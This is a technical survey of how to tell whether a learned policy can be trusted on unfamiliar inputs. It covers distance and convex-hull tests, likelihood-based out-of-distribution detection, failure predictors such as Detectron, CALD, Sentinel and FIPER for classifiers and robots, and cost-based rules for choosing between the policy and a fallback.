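A test input's distance from the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether it lies inside or outside. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, this holds even in the 64-dimensional features of a network trained on that dataset. In pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull. That is roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter (13,621) and less than the average distance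 between two training images (4,838), so classifying these images requires only moderate extrapolation.

Yousefzadeh also shuffled the pixel values and recomputed the distances, which were much larger, by orders of magnitude according to the paper. An increase that large is impossible for the farthest images, because no two images in this space can be more than about 14,100 units apart, but it is plausible that scrambled images lie farther out than real ones.

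In datasets with fewer features, the hull does carry some information about errors. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on 109 datasets and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every label is right. Random forests averaged 0.88 on test points inside the hull and 0.82 outside, and support vector machines averaged 0.85 and 0.76, so performance dropped outside the hull but did not collapse. For two of the three kinds of classifier, performance on test data was almost unrelated to the number of features, which suggests that high dimensions can weaken the similarity test more than they weaken the policy.

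### Distances that become alike

Nearest-neighbour tests rely on some reference inputs being distinctly closer than others. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that this contrast can disappear. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of reference points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a new input drawn independently of them. Let D be the distance from the new input to a reference point, and p any positive constant. The condition is that, as the number of dimensions grows,

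variance of (Dᵖ / average of Dᵖ) → 0

If this condition holds, then for any ε above zero, the farthest reference point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest, with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

If inputs have d independent features, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the squared distance between two inputs averages 2d and has a standard deviation of √(8d). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/d), which is 45% with ten features and 4.5% with a thousand. The theorem doesn't require independent features. Beyer and colleagues give an example that meets its condition even though every feature is correlated with every other.

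The theorem describes a limit, but simulations show how quickly the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances disappears as dimensions are added. With a million points spread evenly along a line, the farthest was about ten million times as far from a new input as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far. A reuse test is more likely to compare the nearest distance with a typical one, as *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) does, but that contrast disappears too. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, where the median distance to the nearest point was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87.

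*New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) later gave conditions under which contrast still disappears when the number of points grows with the dimension. Durrant and Kabán proved a converse of Beyer's theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, to establish when nearest neighbours stay meaningful in any number of dimensions.

A similarity test weakens when the difference that matters is small compared with the random variation in everything else. Concentration of distances alone doesn't prevent the test from working, because if ordinary distances all fall within a narrow range, even a small overall increase stands out.

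### One decisive feature among a thousand

Suppose an input has 1,000 independent standard normal features, and only one of them determines whether the policy will fail. A fault shifts that feature by 5. On average, this makes the squared distance between an ordinary input and a faulty one 25 higher than the squared distance between two ordinary inputs. But the squared distance between ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of √8,000 ≈ 89, so the increase is only 0.28 standard deviations. A test that rejects the largest 1% of ordinary distances would detect the fault about 2% of the time.

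The fault is easy to see in the decisive feature alone, where a shift of 5 is five standard deviations. An engineer who doesn't know which feature matters could check all 1,000 separately. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, each feature needs limits of about ±4.4, and these would catch the fault 72% of the time. The input therefore still contains the information, but the distance obscures it by adding up differences that don't matter.

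*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) shows when such noise overwhelms a real difference. The paper adds independent noise to every feature of an input x and two candidate neighbours, y and z, where y is truly closer to x. If the gap between the two true squared distances grows more slowly than √d, where d is the number of features, the chance of correctly picking y from the noisy data approaches one half as d increases. If the gap grows faster than √d, that chance approaches one.

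The formula gives approximate probabilities for particular cases. Suppose y is identical to x before the noise is added, z differs from x, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| How z differs from x | Right neighbour, 10 features | Right neighbour, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 in one feature | 92% | 59% |
| By 0.5 in every feature | 58% | 98% |

More features therefore help a test detect a change that affects all of them, such as a general loss of image quality, but make a change in a single feature harder to detect. The shopping requests in GPTCache resemble the harder case, because they share most of their wording and differ only in the item that determines the right answer. An embedding's features aren't independent noise, though, so we can't use the formula to predict how often the cache will be wrong.

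Testing a whole batch reduces random variation, but a large number of features can still weaken the test. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that classical two-sample tests are difficult to extend to high-dimensional data, where they can lose power.

### Importance weights that collapse

Small changes in many features also undermine importance weighting, the method that reweights old labelled cases to estimate the new error rate. By the earlier formula, e^(−δ²), a mean shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one normally distributed feature leaves 91% of the effective sample. With independent features, these fractions multiply, so the same shift in each of 100 features leaves

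e^(−100 × 0.3²) = e^(−9) ≈ 1/8,100

A million labelled cases would be equivalent to about 123. With 1,000 cases, the formula gives 0.12, so in practice a handful of cases, perhaps just one, would carry nearly all the weight.

This change would be hard to detect from individual inputs. It raises the average squared distance from the old mean from 100 to 109, but the squared distances of ordinary inputs already have a standard deviation of about 14. A batch of 100 new inputs would reveal the change, because the average of each feature would typically be about three standard errors from its old value. The operator would then know that conditions had changed but would still have no usable estimate of the new error rate.

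The estimate can regain precision if the policy's errors depend on only a few of the features. With four relevant features, weighting by only those four leaves e^(−0.36), or 70%, of the sample. But this requires a justification for ignoring the other 96, because the estimate can be precise but wrong if one of them also affects the errors.

### The most probable input can be untypical

A generative model learns a probability distribution over inputs, and many such models can calculate the density they assign to a new input, called its likelihood. Rejecting inputs with low likelihood is an unreliable test for reuse when the distribution is high-dimensional.

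In the earlier example of 1,000 standard normal features, the density is highest where every feature is zero, about e^500 times higher than at a typical input, but almost no inputs fall near that point. The squared distance from the centre averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 45, so about 99.7% of inputs lie between 29.5 and 33.7 units from the centre. If a broken sensor array reported the average value on every channel, a likelihood test would rate its output as less anomalous than any other input.

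Deep generative models make a similar mistake on real images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 6.4% for one such model, Glow, which means that the house number received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 94% of pairs. Other methods exceeded an AUROC of 90% on the same task.

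One early remedy was a typicality test, which asks whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value instead of whether it is high. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) gives the score for a batch of M inputs as

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's distribution. With M = 1, the score works on single inputs. It rejects the broken sensor array, whose value of −log p is 22 standard deviations below the average. But it accepts an input with one feature at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero, because that input is a typical distance from the centre.

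Li and colleagues object that typicality has much the same faults as density, since there is no obvious reason to judge an input by its distance from the centre instead of by some other property. They also point out that likelihood depends on distinctions that may not matter. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, but a model treats cats as one kind and divides dogs into 100 equally common breeds. Any particular dog will then seem about 100 times less likely than a cat.

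Researchers still disagree about why the house numbers score so highly. Kim and colleagues list several explanations. Simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, and models may learn local correlations between pixels instead of what the picture shows. Some researchers blame errors in the fitted model, in which case a better model might solve the problem. Others argue that even a perfect model would fail, because density depends on how the data are represented. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If the same data are recorded as x², the first value has nine times the density of the second. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the dispute between the typicality and model-error explanations, and the move towards tests on a model's internal representations.

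More training doesn't remove the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again found that models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, a set of face photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. Partly trained models usually detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

Likelihood works much better on ordinary tables than on images. Kim and colleagues compared it with 13 other methods on 47 tabular datasets, most of which have fewer than 100 features. Likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, but they tuned every method on these same datasets, so all the scores are probably optimistic. They also looked for cases where likelihood did clearly worse than most other methods, and found few. This criterion excludes a dataset called yeast, where likelihood did worse than a coin flip, because most of the other methods did too. They attribute the contrast with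 images to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

### When a low intrinsic dimension helps

The standard reply to these results is that real data don't fill the high-dimensional space they lie in. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but its content may depend on far fewer variables, such as the object, its position and the lighting. The number of variables needed to describe the data is called their intrinsic dimension.

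Beyer and colleagues also tested this case by generating points from two random variables and recording up to 100 features, each a fixed combination of the two. The contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions. They also describe data that form tight clusters, where distance remains meaningful because an input inside a known cluster is much closer to that cluster's points than to anything else. This structure helps a reuse test, which only has to determine whether the input is near any known cluster, even though all the other clusters are about equally far away.

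Coverage improves for the same reason. If new inputs stay on a smooth two-dimensional sheet within a ten-dimensional space, the number of validated points needed grows roughly with the square of the required precision instead of its tenth power. A strongly curved sheet needs more points because it has more area to cover.

A hull test can weaken in high dimensions even when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The sample needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Yet a point outside the hull can be very close to the data. If 1,000 reference points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, for example, a new point on the circle halfway between two adjacent ones lies outside the hull,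 but only 0.000005 from its edge and 0.003 from the nearest reference point. A nearest-neighbour test with a sensible threshold would accept it.

These benefits assume that new inputs lie on the same sheet as the validated ones, but an OOD input may lie off it. Such an input can be easier to detect, as long as the test still measures distance from the sheet, as Mahalanobis distance did for the engine running fast on little fuel.

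### What an embedding discards

Reducing the number of dimensions can remove noise, but also evidence of a fault. Vandaele and colleagues give an example where it helped, using measurements of 1,770 genes in cells that develop along branching paths. Connecting each cell to its nearest neighbours in the full data produced false links between branches. Projecting the cells onto the two directions of greatest variation before finding neighbours largely avoided this. The differences between branches were strong in those two directions, while noise affected every gene.

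The engine readings show the opposite result. The direction in which speed and fuel flow rise together accounts for 95% of their variance, so an engineer might keep only that one. The suspicious reading (2, −2) then projects onto zero, the same value as an average engine, because all the evidence of the fault was in the discarded direction, which accounts for the other 5%.

A trained embedding keeps whatever helped with its training task, but the difference that matters for a new input may be something else, as it was for the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), a short account of work in progress, reports that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in a network's features, and vice versa. An embedding can therefore create false matches as well as remove them.

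In Kim and colleagues' tests, likelihood detected anomalies in embeddings of CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95, but the figure was only 0.58 for embeddings of SVHN images and 0.50 for those of film reviews. None of the six deep-learning methods tested alongside it did better than 0.58 on the SVHN embeddings or 0.54 on the reviews, which suggests that these embeddings had lost or obscured the differences needed to detect anomalies.

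A good embedding can also account for most of the performance that people credit to a detector. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) disturb each image before a generative model scores it, more strongly if the image is less similar to a bank of known ones. This restores the expected order of likelihoods, even when the model receives only noise in place of the image. In that case, the useful information must come from the similarity comparison.

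If an embedding maps two inputs to the same point, any test that uses only the embedding must accept both or reject both. If the policy also works from that embedding, it gives both inputs the same output, so when they need different answers it is wrong on at least one. Changing the test's threshold or adding reference data doesn't help the test distinguish the two inputs.

Engineers can check for such losses before deployment. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance. This can detect poor contrast, but not a difference that the representation leaves out. To find missing differences, engineers can collect pairs of inputs that look alike but need different answers, and pairs that look different but need the same answer. For the shopping assistant, they would compare the request for AAA batteries with the request for a USB-C cable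 and with a reworded request for the same batteries. If the cable request is closer to the original than the reworded one is, any distance threshold that accepts the reworded request will also accept the cable request. This method can't reveal losses that nobody thought to test for.

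## Predicting that the policy will fail

The operator needs to know whether the policy will get an input wrong, and failure prediction tests for this directly. A better embedding may help a detector recognise unfamiliar inputs, but that doesn't establish whether the policy will fail on them. Failure prediction can use many of the same scores as OOD detection, but researchers judge it by how well it separates the policy's errors from its successes.

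### Model scope instead of distribution

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. A good reuse test rejects inputs outside that set, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining the model changes it.

Scope also has a clearer boundary than a distribution does. When the researchers brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but the classifier's label for each photograph is either right or wrong.

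They then simulated a perfect OOD detector to measure how much it would help image classifiers in 54 scenarios, which they could do because they knew which images came from the original dataset. The detector did best when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, but even then it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

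The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. If half of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector misses 250 of 5,250 errors, or 4.8%. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it misses 495 of 595, or 83%.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the best method for detecting OOD images wasn't always the best for detecting errors. One method accepts an image only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training data. Removing the training images that the classifier got wrong made the boxes tighter, and the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

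*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that land by camera. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did poorly at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates the two tasks together and finds that OOD methods make a classifier notably more reliable when new inputs are very different from the old ones, but help only slightly when the two are similar.

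The simplest failure predictor is the policy's own confidence. It detected OOD inputs poorly in the tests by Li and colleagues, but it is more relevant to predicting errors. However, it misses errors that the policy makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is a single number, so an image's features can change in many ways without affecting it. Their method, CANARY, also measures how typical the remaining features are for the predicted class. It matched or improved the ranking of errors in 382 of 385 comparisons under changed conditions, though a better ranking can still leave many confident errors undetected.

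### Models that agree and are wrong

Another way to find confident errors is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. When two models disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. It follows that

share of inputs on which they disagree ≤ error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2

If two classifiers disagree on 12% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 6% or more. But agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs disagree on 18% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on none if they err on the same inputs.

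Models trained on the same data often make the same errors. Five networks trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, as in the earlier experiment, would probably all label a dog "cat", and training five more wouldn't help.

Ensembles also become less informative as conditions move further from the training data. In a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, cited in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates, but every method's estimates got worse as the covariate shift grew.

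### Forcing models to disagree

Models that agree by default may still be able to disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues' search for rival classifiers relies on this, but their algorithm handles only yes-or-no answers, requires very large samples and has no protection against overfitting. Ginsberg and colleagues turned the idea into a practical test called Detectron, which works on a batch of unlabelled inputs:

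1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the policy to give the right answers on the original training data and to contradict the policy on the new batch.
2. Train further classifiers, each on the inputs that no earlier one has contradicted, and record the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts.
3. Repeat the process with unseen inputs from the original distribution, and raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new batch.

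A rival that contradicts the policy on familiar inputs is likely to get similar training cases wrong. The test relies on this making the policy harder to contradict on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

With only two classes, a rival can contradict the policy by giving the opposite answer. For N classes, Ginsberg and colleagues devised a disagreement loss:

disagreement loss = −(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log p(c), summed over every class c except the policy's answer

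Training lowers this loss by moving probability away from the policy's answer and spreading it over the other classes. With three classes, a rival that gives the policy's answer 98% and the other two classes 1% each has a loss of 4.6. If it gives the other two 50% each, the loss falls to 0.69. For a batch of m inputs, each disagreement gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing with the policy on all m inputs counts for less than getting one more training case right.

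Detectron outperformed existing tests for covariate shift on images and tables, especially with as few as ten new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues note that an earlier method needed about 200. But a successful contradiction shows only that the training data don't determine the answer. The policy may still be right, so Detectron can raise false alarms.

### How CALD works

Detectron has to train new classifiers for each batch. This is impractical for TabPFN and similar networks, because their developers train them only once, on millions of synthetic tables. CALD, the detector by Nguyen and colleagues, instead temporarily changes the decoder, the last part of the network, which produces the class probabilities.

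CALD combines two losses. The anchor loss measures the network's error on a small, fixed set of labelled rows from the validated regime. The other is Detectron's disagreement loss, applied to the network's own predictions on the new batch. CALD trains for 50 steps to reduce their sum, then uses the final anchor loss as its score.

An unusually low anchor loss triggers the alarm. On a familiar batch, the network is confident, and the changes needed to make it contradict itself also damage its answers on the anchor rows, so the anchor loss stays high. On an unfamiliar batch, the two goals interfere less and the anchor loss can fall. For a small training step of size η,

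change in anchor loss ≈ −η × (g_a · g_a) − η × (g_a · g_e)

where g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, g_a · g_e is negative and offsets some of the improvement. If they are unrelated, it is close to zero.

To calibrate the test, CALD repeats the procedure on 50 batches from the validated regime, restoring the original decoder each time. It raises an alarm only if the score for a new batch falls below the 5% quantile of those 50 scores.

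### CALD on harmful and benign shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets, using TabPFN and a similar network called TabICL. They called a shift harmful if it cut accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which made seven of the shifts harmful and seven benign. A good detector raises an alarm on harmful shifts but not on benign ones. The table shows averages over each group for CALD and three of the 15 other methods they tested.

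| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| A version of MMD | 94% | 17% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best trade-off between harmful and benign shifts. The averages support this only for TabICL, and even there CALD is only modestly better than the highest class probability. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset using known OOD data, which an operator wouldn't have, but a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection performance.

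The results on the Adult Income dataset most clearly support testing for harm. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift, and CALD raised no alarms, but 12 of the 15 other methods raised one on every batch. On Bank Marketing, CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches, although the shift counted as benign because accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the cutoff. An operator who tolerates a drop of only 3 points would consider those alarms correct.

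In a simulation, CALD detected shifts more often as they became more harmful. Its detection rate stayed close to chance when a small shift moved the inputs along the class boundary without affecting accuracy. Larger harmless shifts of this kind raised alarms, so CALD still responds to novelty as well as harm. It also missed the concept shifts described earlier.

The theory behind CALD is weaker than the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift if the two gradients become nearly unrelated. They estimated that this condition held on none of their ten benchmarks. When they measured the gradients directly, they found the predicted difference between familiar and shifted batches on nine of the ten. The difference was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and UCI Heart, the two datasets where the anchor losses were hardest to tell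 apart. This supports their explanation of why CALD works, but the theory doesn't guarantee that CALD will detect shifts of realistic size.

### Robots that create their own inputs

CALD needs a batch of inputs, but a robot has to decide whether to continue its current task. Its actions also determine what it sees next. If a gripper knocks over a cup, the next camera image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's response may make matters worse. A run can therefore fail through a series of small errors, none of which looks serious alone.

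The robot policies below learn from human demonstrations and generate a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. They can generate different chunks from the same observation, which makes uncertainty harder to measure. If a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, two very different chunks may both be good.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a failure detector that runs two detectors in parallel and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports Sentinel's full results.

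The first looks for erratic behaviour. A robot typically executes only the start of each chunk before the policy generates another, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. Sentinel samples many chunks each time and measures how much the distribution of actions in the overlap has changed. It raises an alarm when the changes over the run add up to more than a threshold set from successful runs. Comparing distributions avoids most false alarms when the robot has two good options, because both appear among the samples each time.

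A robot may act consistently while putting an object in the wrong place, so the second detector sends video of the run to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model also receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, so this detector suits failures that develop slowly.

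In Close Box, a simulated task for two mobile robots, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs after the researchers changed the size of the box. Three detectors based on embedding similarity raised a false alarm in every successful run. The temporal-consistency detector did so in only 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures.

Without its vision-language model, Sentinel caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly failed by making no progress. Adding the model raised this to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

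### Requiring two warnings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a different design, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two detectors agree, to avoid stopping a robot that is coping well with something new.

Its first score uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One network, with fixed random weights, turns the policy's embedding of the observation into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. Its error is the score, and it tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations because the network wasn't trained on them.

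The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. FIPER samples many chunks, divides the possible actions into bins and calculates how widely the samples spread across the bins. If half the samples steer left of an obstacle and half steer right, they may occupy only two bins, giving an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If they spread evenly over 20 bins, the entropy is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Variance would be less useful because it can be high even when the policy has two clear plans.

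FIPER adds up each score over a recent time window, so a single odd moment is less likely to trigger an alarm. It sets both thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows results for five tasks, with altered conditions in some of the test runs.

| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures flagged | Successes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
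| Both scores | Varies during the run | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score | Varies during the run | 100% | 5% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 43% |

Römer and colleagues report the first row as their main result. If 50 of 1,000 runs would fail, this version would flag about 46 of them, along with about 330 of the 950 successful runs, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. They also chose the window size and threshold type by performance on the test tasks, so the results may overstate its performance.

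FIPER guarantees a limit on false alarms for new successful runs under the original conditions, with every type of threshold except the one in the first row. None of the thresholds has a guaranteed limit on missed failures. Römer and colleagues explain that such a limit would require failure data, and Agia gives the same reason for Sentinel's lack of one.

Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for Sentinel's temporal-consistency score on PushT, a simulated pushing task. Römer and colleagues measured 71% on data from the same source. The two groups set their thresholds differently. Römer and colleagues also criticise summing scores over the whole run, because failed runs tend to last longer and so accumulate higher totals. A detector that does this may recognise a failure only after most of the run is over.

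### Learning from labelled failures

When developers can let a policy fail safely, for instance in simulation, they can train a predictor on failures as well as successes. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, did this for three vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. They added a small network, the failure prediction head, that uses the policy's internal features to estimate the chance that the current run will fail. When this estimate triggers an alarm, the robot retraces its recent movements and tries again.

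For π0.5, the largest of the three policies, Landeg and Tambe trained the head on data from 14,000 simulated runs, of which 676 failed. On 2,772 other runs, including 135 failures, its AUROC was 0.977. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the share of failures it flagged from 80% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%.

The stricter threshold misses about 27 failures and stops about 53 successful runs, while the looser one misses about 5 and stops about 161. The looser threshold catches 22 more failures but also raises 108 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed failure does more than five times as much harm as a needless stop.

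Those figures come from scoring a sample of moments in each run. When the head operated throughout 30,000 runs, split equally among the three policies, only 29 runs failed without an alarm. Operating throughout gave the head more chances to detect trouble, but the count of missed failures doesn't show how many alarms were necessary.

### The predictor has a validated regime too

A failure predictor is itself a learned policy that maps an input to a decision to accept or reject. Its accuracy is measured under particular conditions, so the operator has to decide whether it still works in new ones. Adding a second predictor to check the first does not remove this problem, because the second also has to be validated under particular conditions.

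The policy and its predictor may also get worse together. Suppose a policy fails on 5% of inputs and its predictor catches 80% of the failures, so false acceptances make up 1% of all inputs. If new conditions raise the failure rate to 20% and the predictor catches only 40% of failures, false acceptances rise to 12%. The risk of a shared decline is greater when the predictor uses the policy's own features as input, as Landeg and Tambe's does. If those features don't distinguish a full cup from an empty one, neither the policy nor the predictor can respond to the difference.

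Developers can train a predictor only on successes, without anticipating every kind of failure. But its accuracy then depends on failures looking different from the successes it has seen, and on new successes looking similar to them. The first condition didn't hold in the tests where robots mostly made no progress, and Sentinel's consistency detector missed 56% of those failures. The second didn't hold in Close Box, where the embedding detectors flagged every success with a resized box.

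Tests on unseen tasks provide better evidence, but there is little of it so far. Landeg and Tambe trained a head on the medium-difficulty tasks in MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks, and used it on all 50. The policy's success rate rose from 72.3% to between 74.8% and 77.5%, depending on the settings for retreating and retrying. These figures include the tasks used for training and measure the benefit of retrying, not how accurately the head predicted failure on new tasks. They also cite SAFE, an earlier predictor that transferred across tasks and policies.

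Sentinel's vision-language model needed no training on the robot's tasks, but its accuracy varied with conditions. It caught 77% of failures in the simulated Close Box tests and nine of ten with the real chair. Agia suggests that real images may be easier for it to interpret than simulated ones. An operator would therefore have to test it on their own camera and task, even though its training data was far broader than any robot policy's.

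Another approach is to predict which detector will work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses geometric properties of a network's features to recommend a shortlist of detectors, without OOD examples for that network. Researchers fitted the method on one type of image classifier, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. Its shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available choice than always using the strongest single detector. However, the recommendations also depend on a pattern learned from particular networks and shifts.

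A predictor can still be worth using if it has been validated in a wider range of conditions than the policy. For example, it may be able to recognise that a robot has dropped a cup in many kitchens where the robot can't reliably pick one up. To establish this, developers have to run the policy in those kitchens, record which runs fail and check how many of the failures the predictor catches. Another model's judgments can replace those records only if someone has also checked that model against known outcomes.

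## Setting the acceptance rule and the fallback

After a reuse test produces a score, someone still has to choose how much risk to accept. That choice depends on how serious a failure would be and on what the system would do if it didn't reuse the policy.

### Weighing a failure against the fallback

Let p be the probability that the policy fails on an input, C the cost of a failure, and c the extra cost of using the fallback. Reuse costs p × C on average, so it is the cheaper choice when

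p × C < c, or p < c / C

If a failure carries a loss of 1,000 and the fallback a loss of 5, the policy should act only when its failure probability is below 0.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 598 trials without a failure, by the earlier zero-failure calculation.

The rule assumes that the fallback always works. If the fallback fails with probability q, and its failures cost as much as the policy's, the condition becomes (p − q) × C < c. With q at 2% and c at 0.5% of C, reuse is worthwhile if the policy's failure probability p is below 2.5%.

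Reducing the harm from a failure also permits more reuse. If the system reuses only actions that it can undo, as GenCache did, the loss from a failure might be 20 instead of 1,000. The limit on p then rises to 25%, which takes only 11 failure-free trials to show. If nobody wants to put a number on the harm from a failure, operators can set the limit on p directly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard in commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, showing it by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

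No trials have measured the policy's probability of failure, p, outside the validated regime. The decision to reuse it there has to rest on an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the right answer changes as conditions change, or on a separate check of what the policy proposes to do. Without either, p could be as high as 1, and reuse is clearly worthwhile only if even a failure would be better than using the fallback.

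### When most refusals are false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and misses 60% of OOD ones, slightly better than the simplest confidence score did in the tests by Li and colleagues. It lets 60 OOD inputs through and rejects 40, but it also rejects 495 ordinary inputs, so only 7.5% of the inputs it rejects are OOD.

Whether an operator should switch off a detector that is wrong in more than nine refusals out of ten depends on how often the policy fails on OOD inputs, which the detector doesn't measure. The table gives the total cost for all 10,000 inputs, using the costs of 1,000 and 5. It assumes that the policy never fails on ordinary inputs and that the fallback never fails at all.

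| Policy's failure rate on OOD inputs | Always reuse | Use the detector | Always use the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 62,675 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 32,675 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,675 | 50,000 |

If the policy fails on half of the OOD inputs, the detector is worth having despite its false alarms. If it fails on only 5% of them, the refusals do more harm than the failures they prevent would. If it fails on all of them, 60 of the 9,465 inputs that the detector accepts, or 0.63%, lead to failures. That rate is too high, so refusing every input does the least harm.

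### Stricter thresholds for unknown conditions

An operator with no evidence about new conditions can at least demand more confidence from the policy there. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, do this for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible intents behind a bank customer's message. Their system estimates the risk that an answer is wrong from signals such as how the model spreads its probability over the options. It answers only if the estimate is below a threshold:

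1. For each known regime, it splits the labelled calibration examples in half and uses the first half to propose thresholds.
2. It tests these on the second half, starting with the strictest. A threshold passes if the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate of the answered inputs is below the target, at 90% confidence. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system keeps the last threshold that passed.
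3. It assigns each new input to the nearest known regime, measured in an embedding. If the input is farther away than 95% of that regime's reference inputs, the system treats it as unknown.
4. For unknown inputs, and for all inputs after an alarm about the stream as a whole, it uses the stricter of two thresholds. One comes from ordinary data and the other from two tasks chosen to stand in for unfamiliar conditions.

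A detected shift can therefore only reduce reuse. An earlier version that included distance in the risk estimate itself exceeded its error targets more often.

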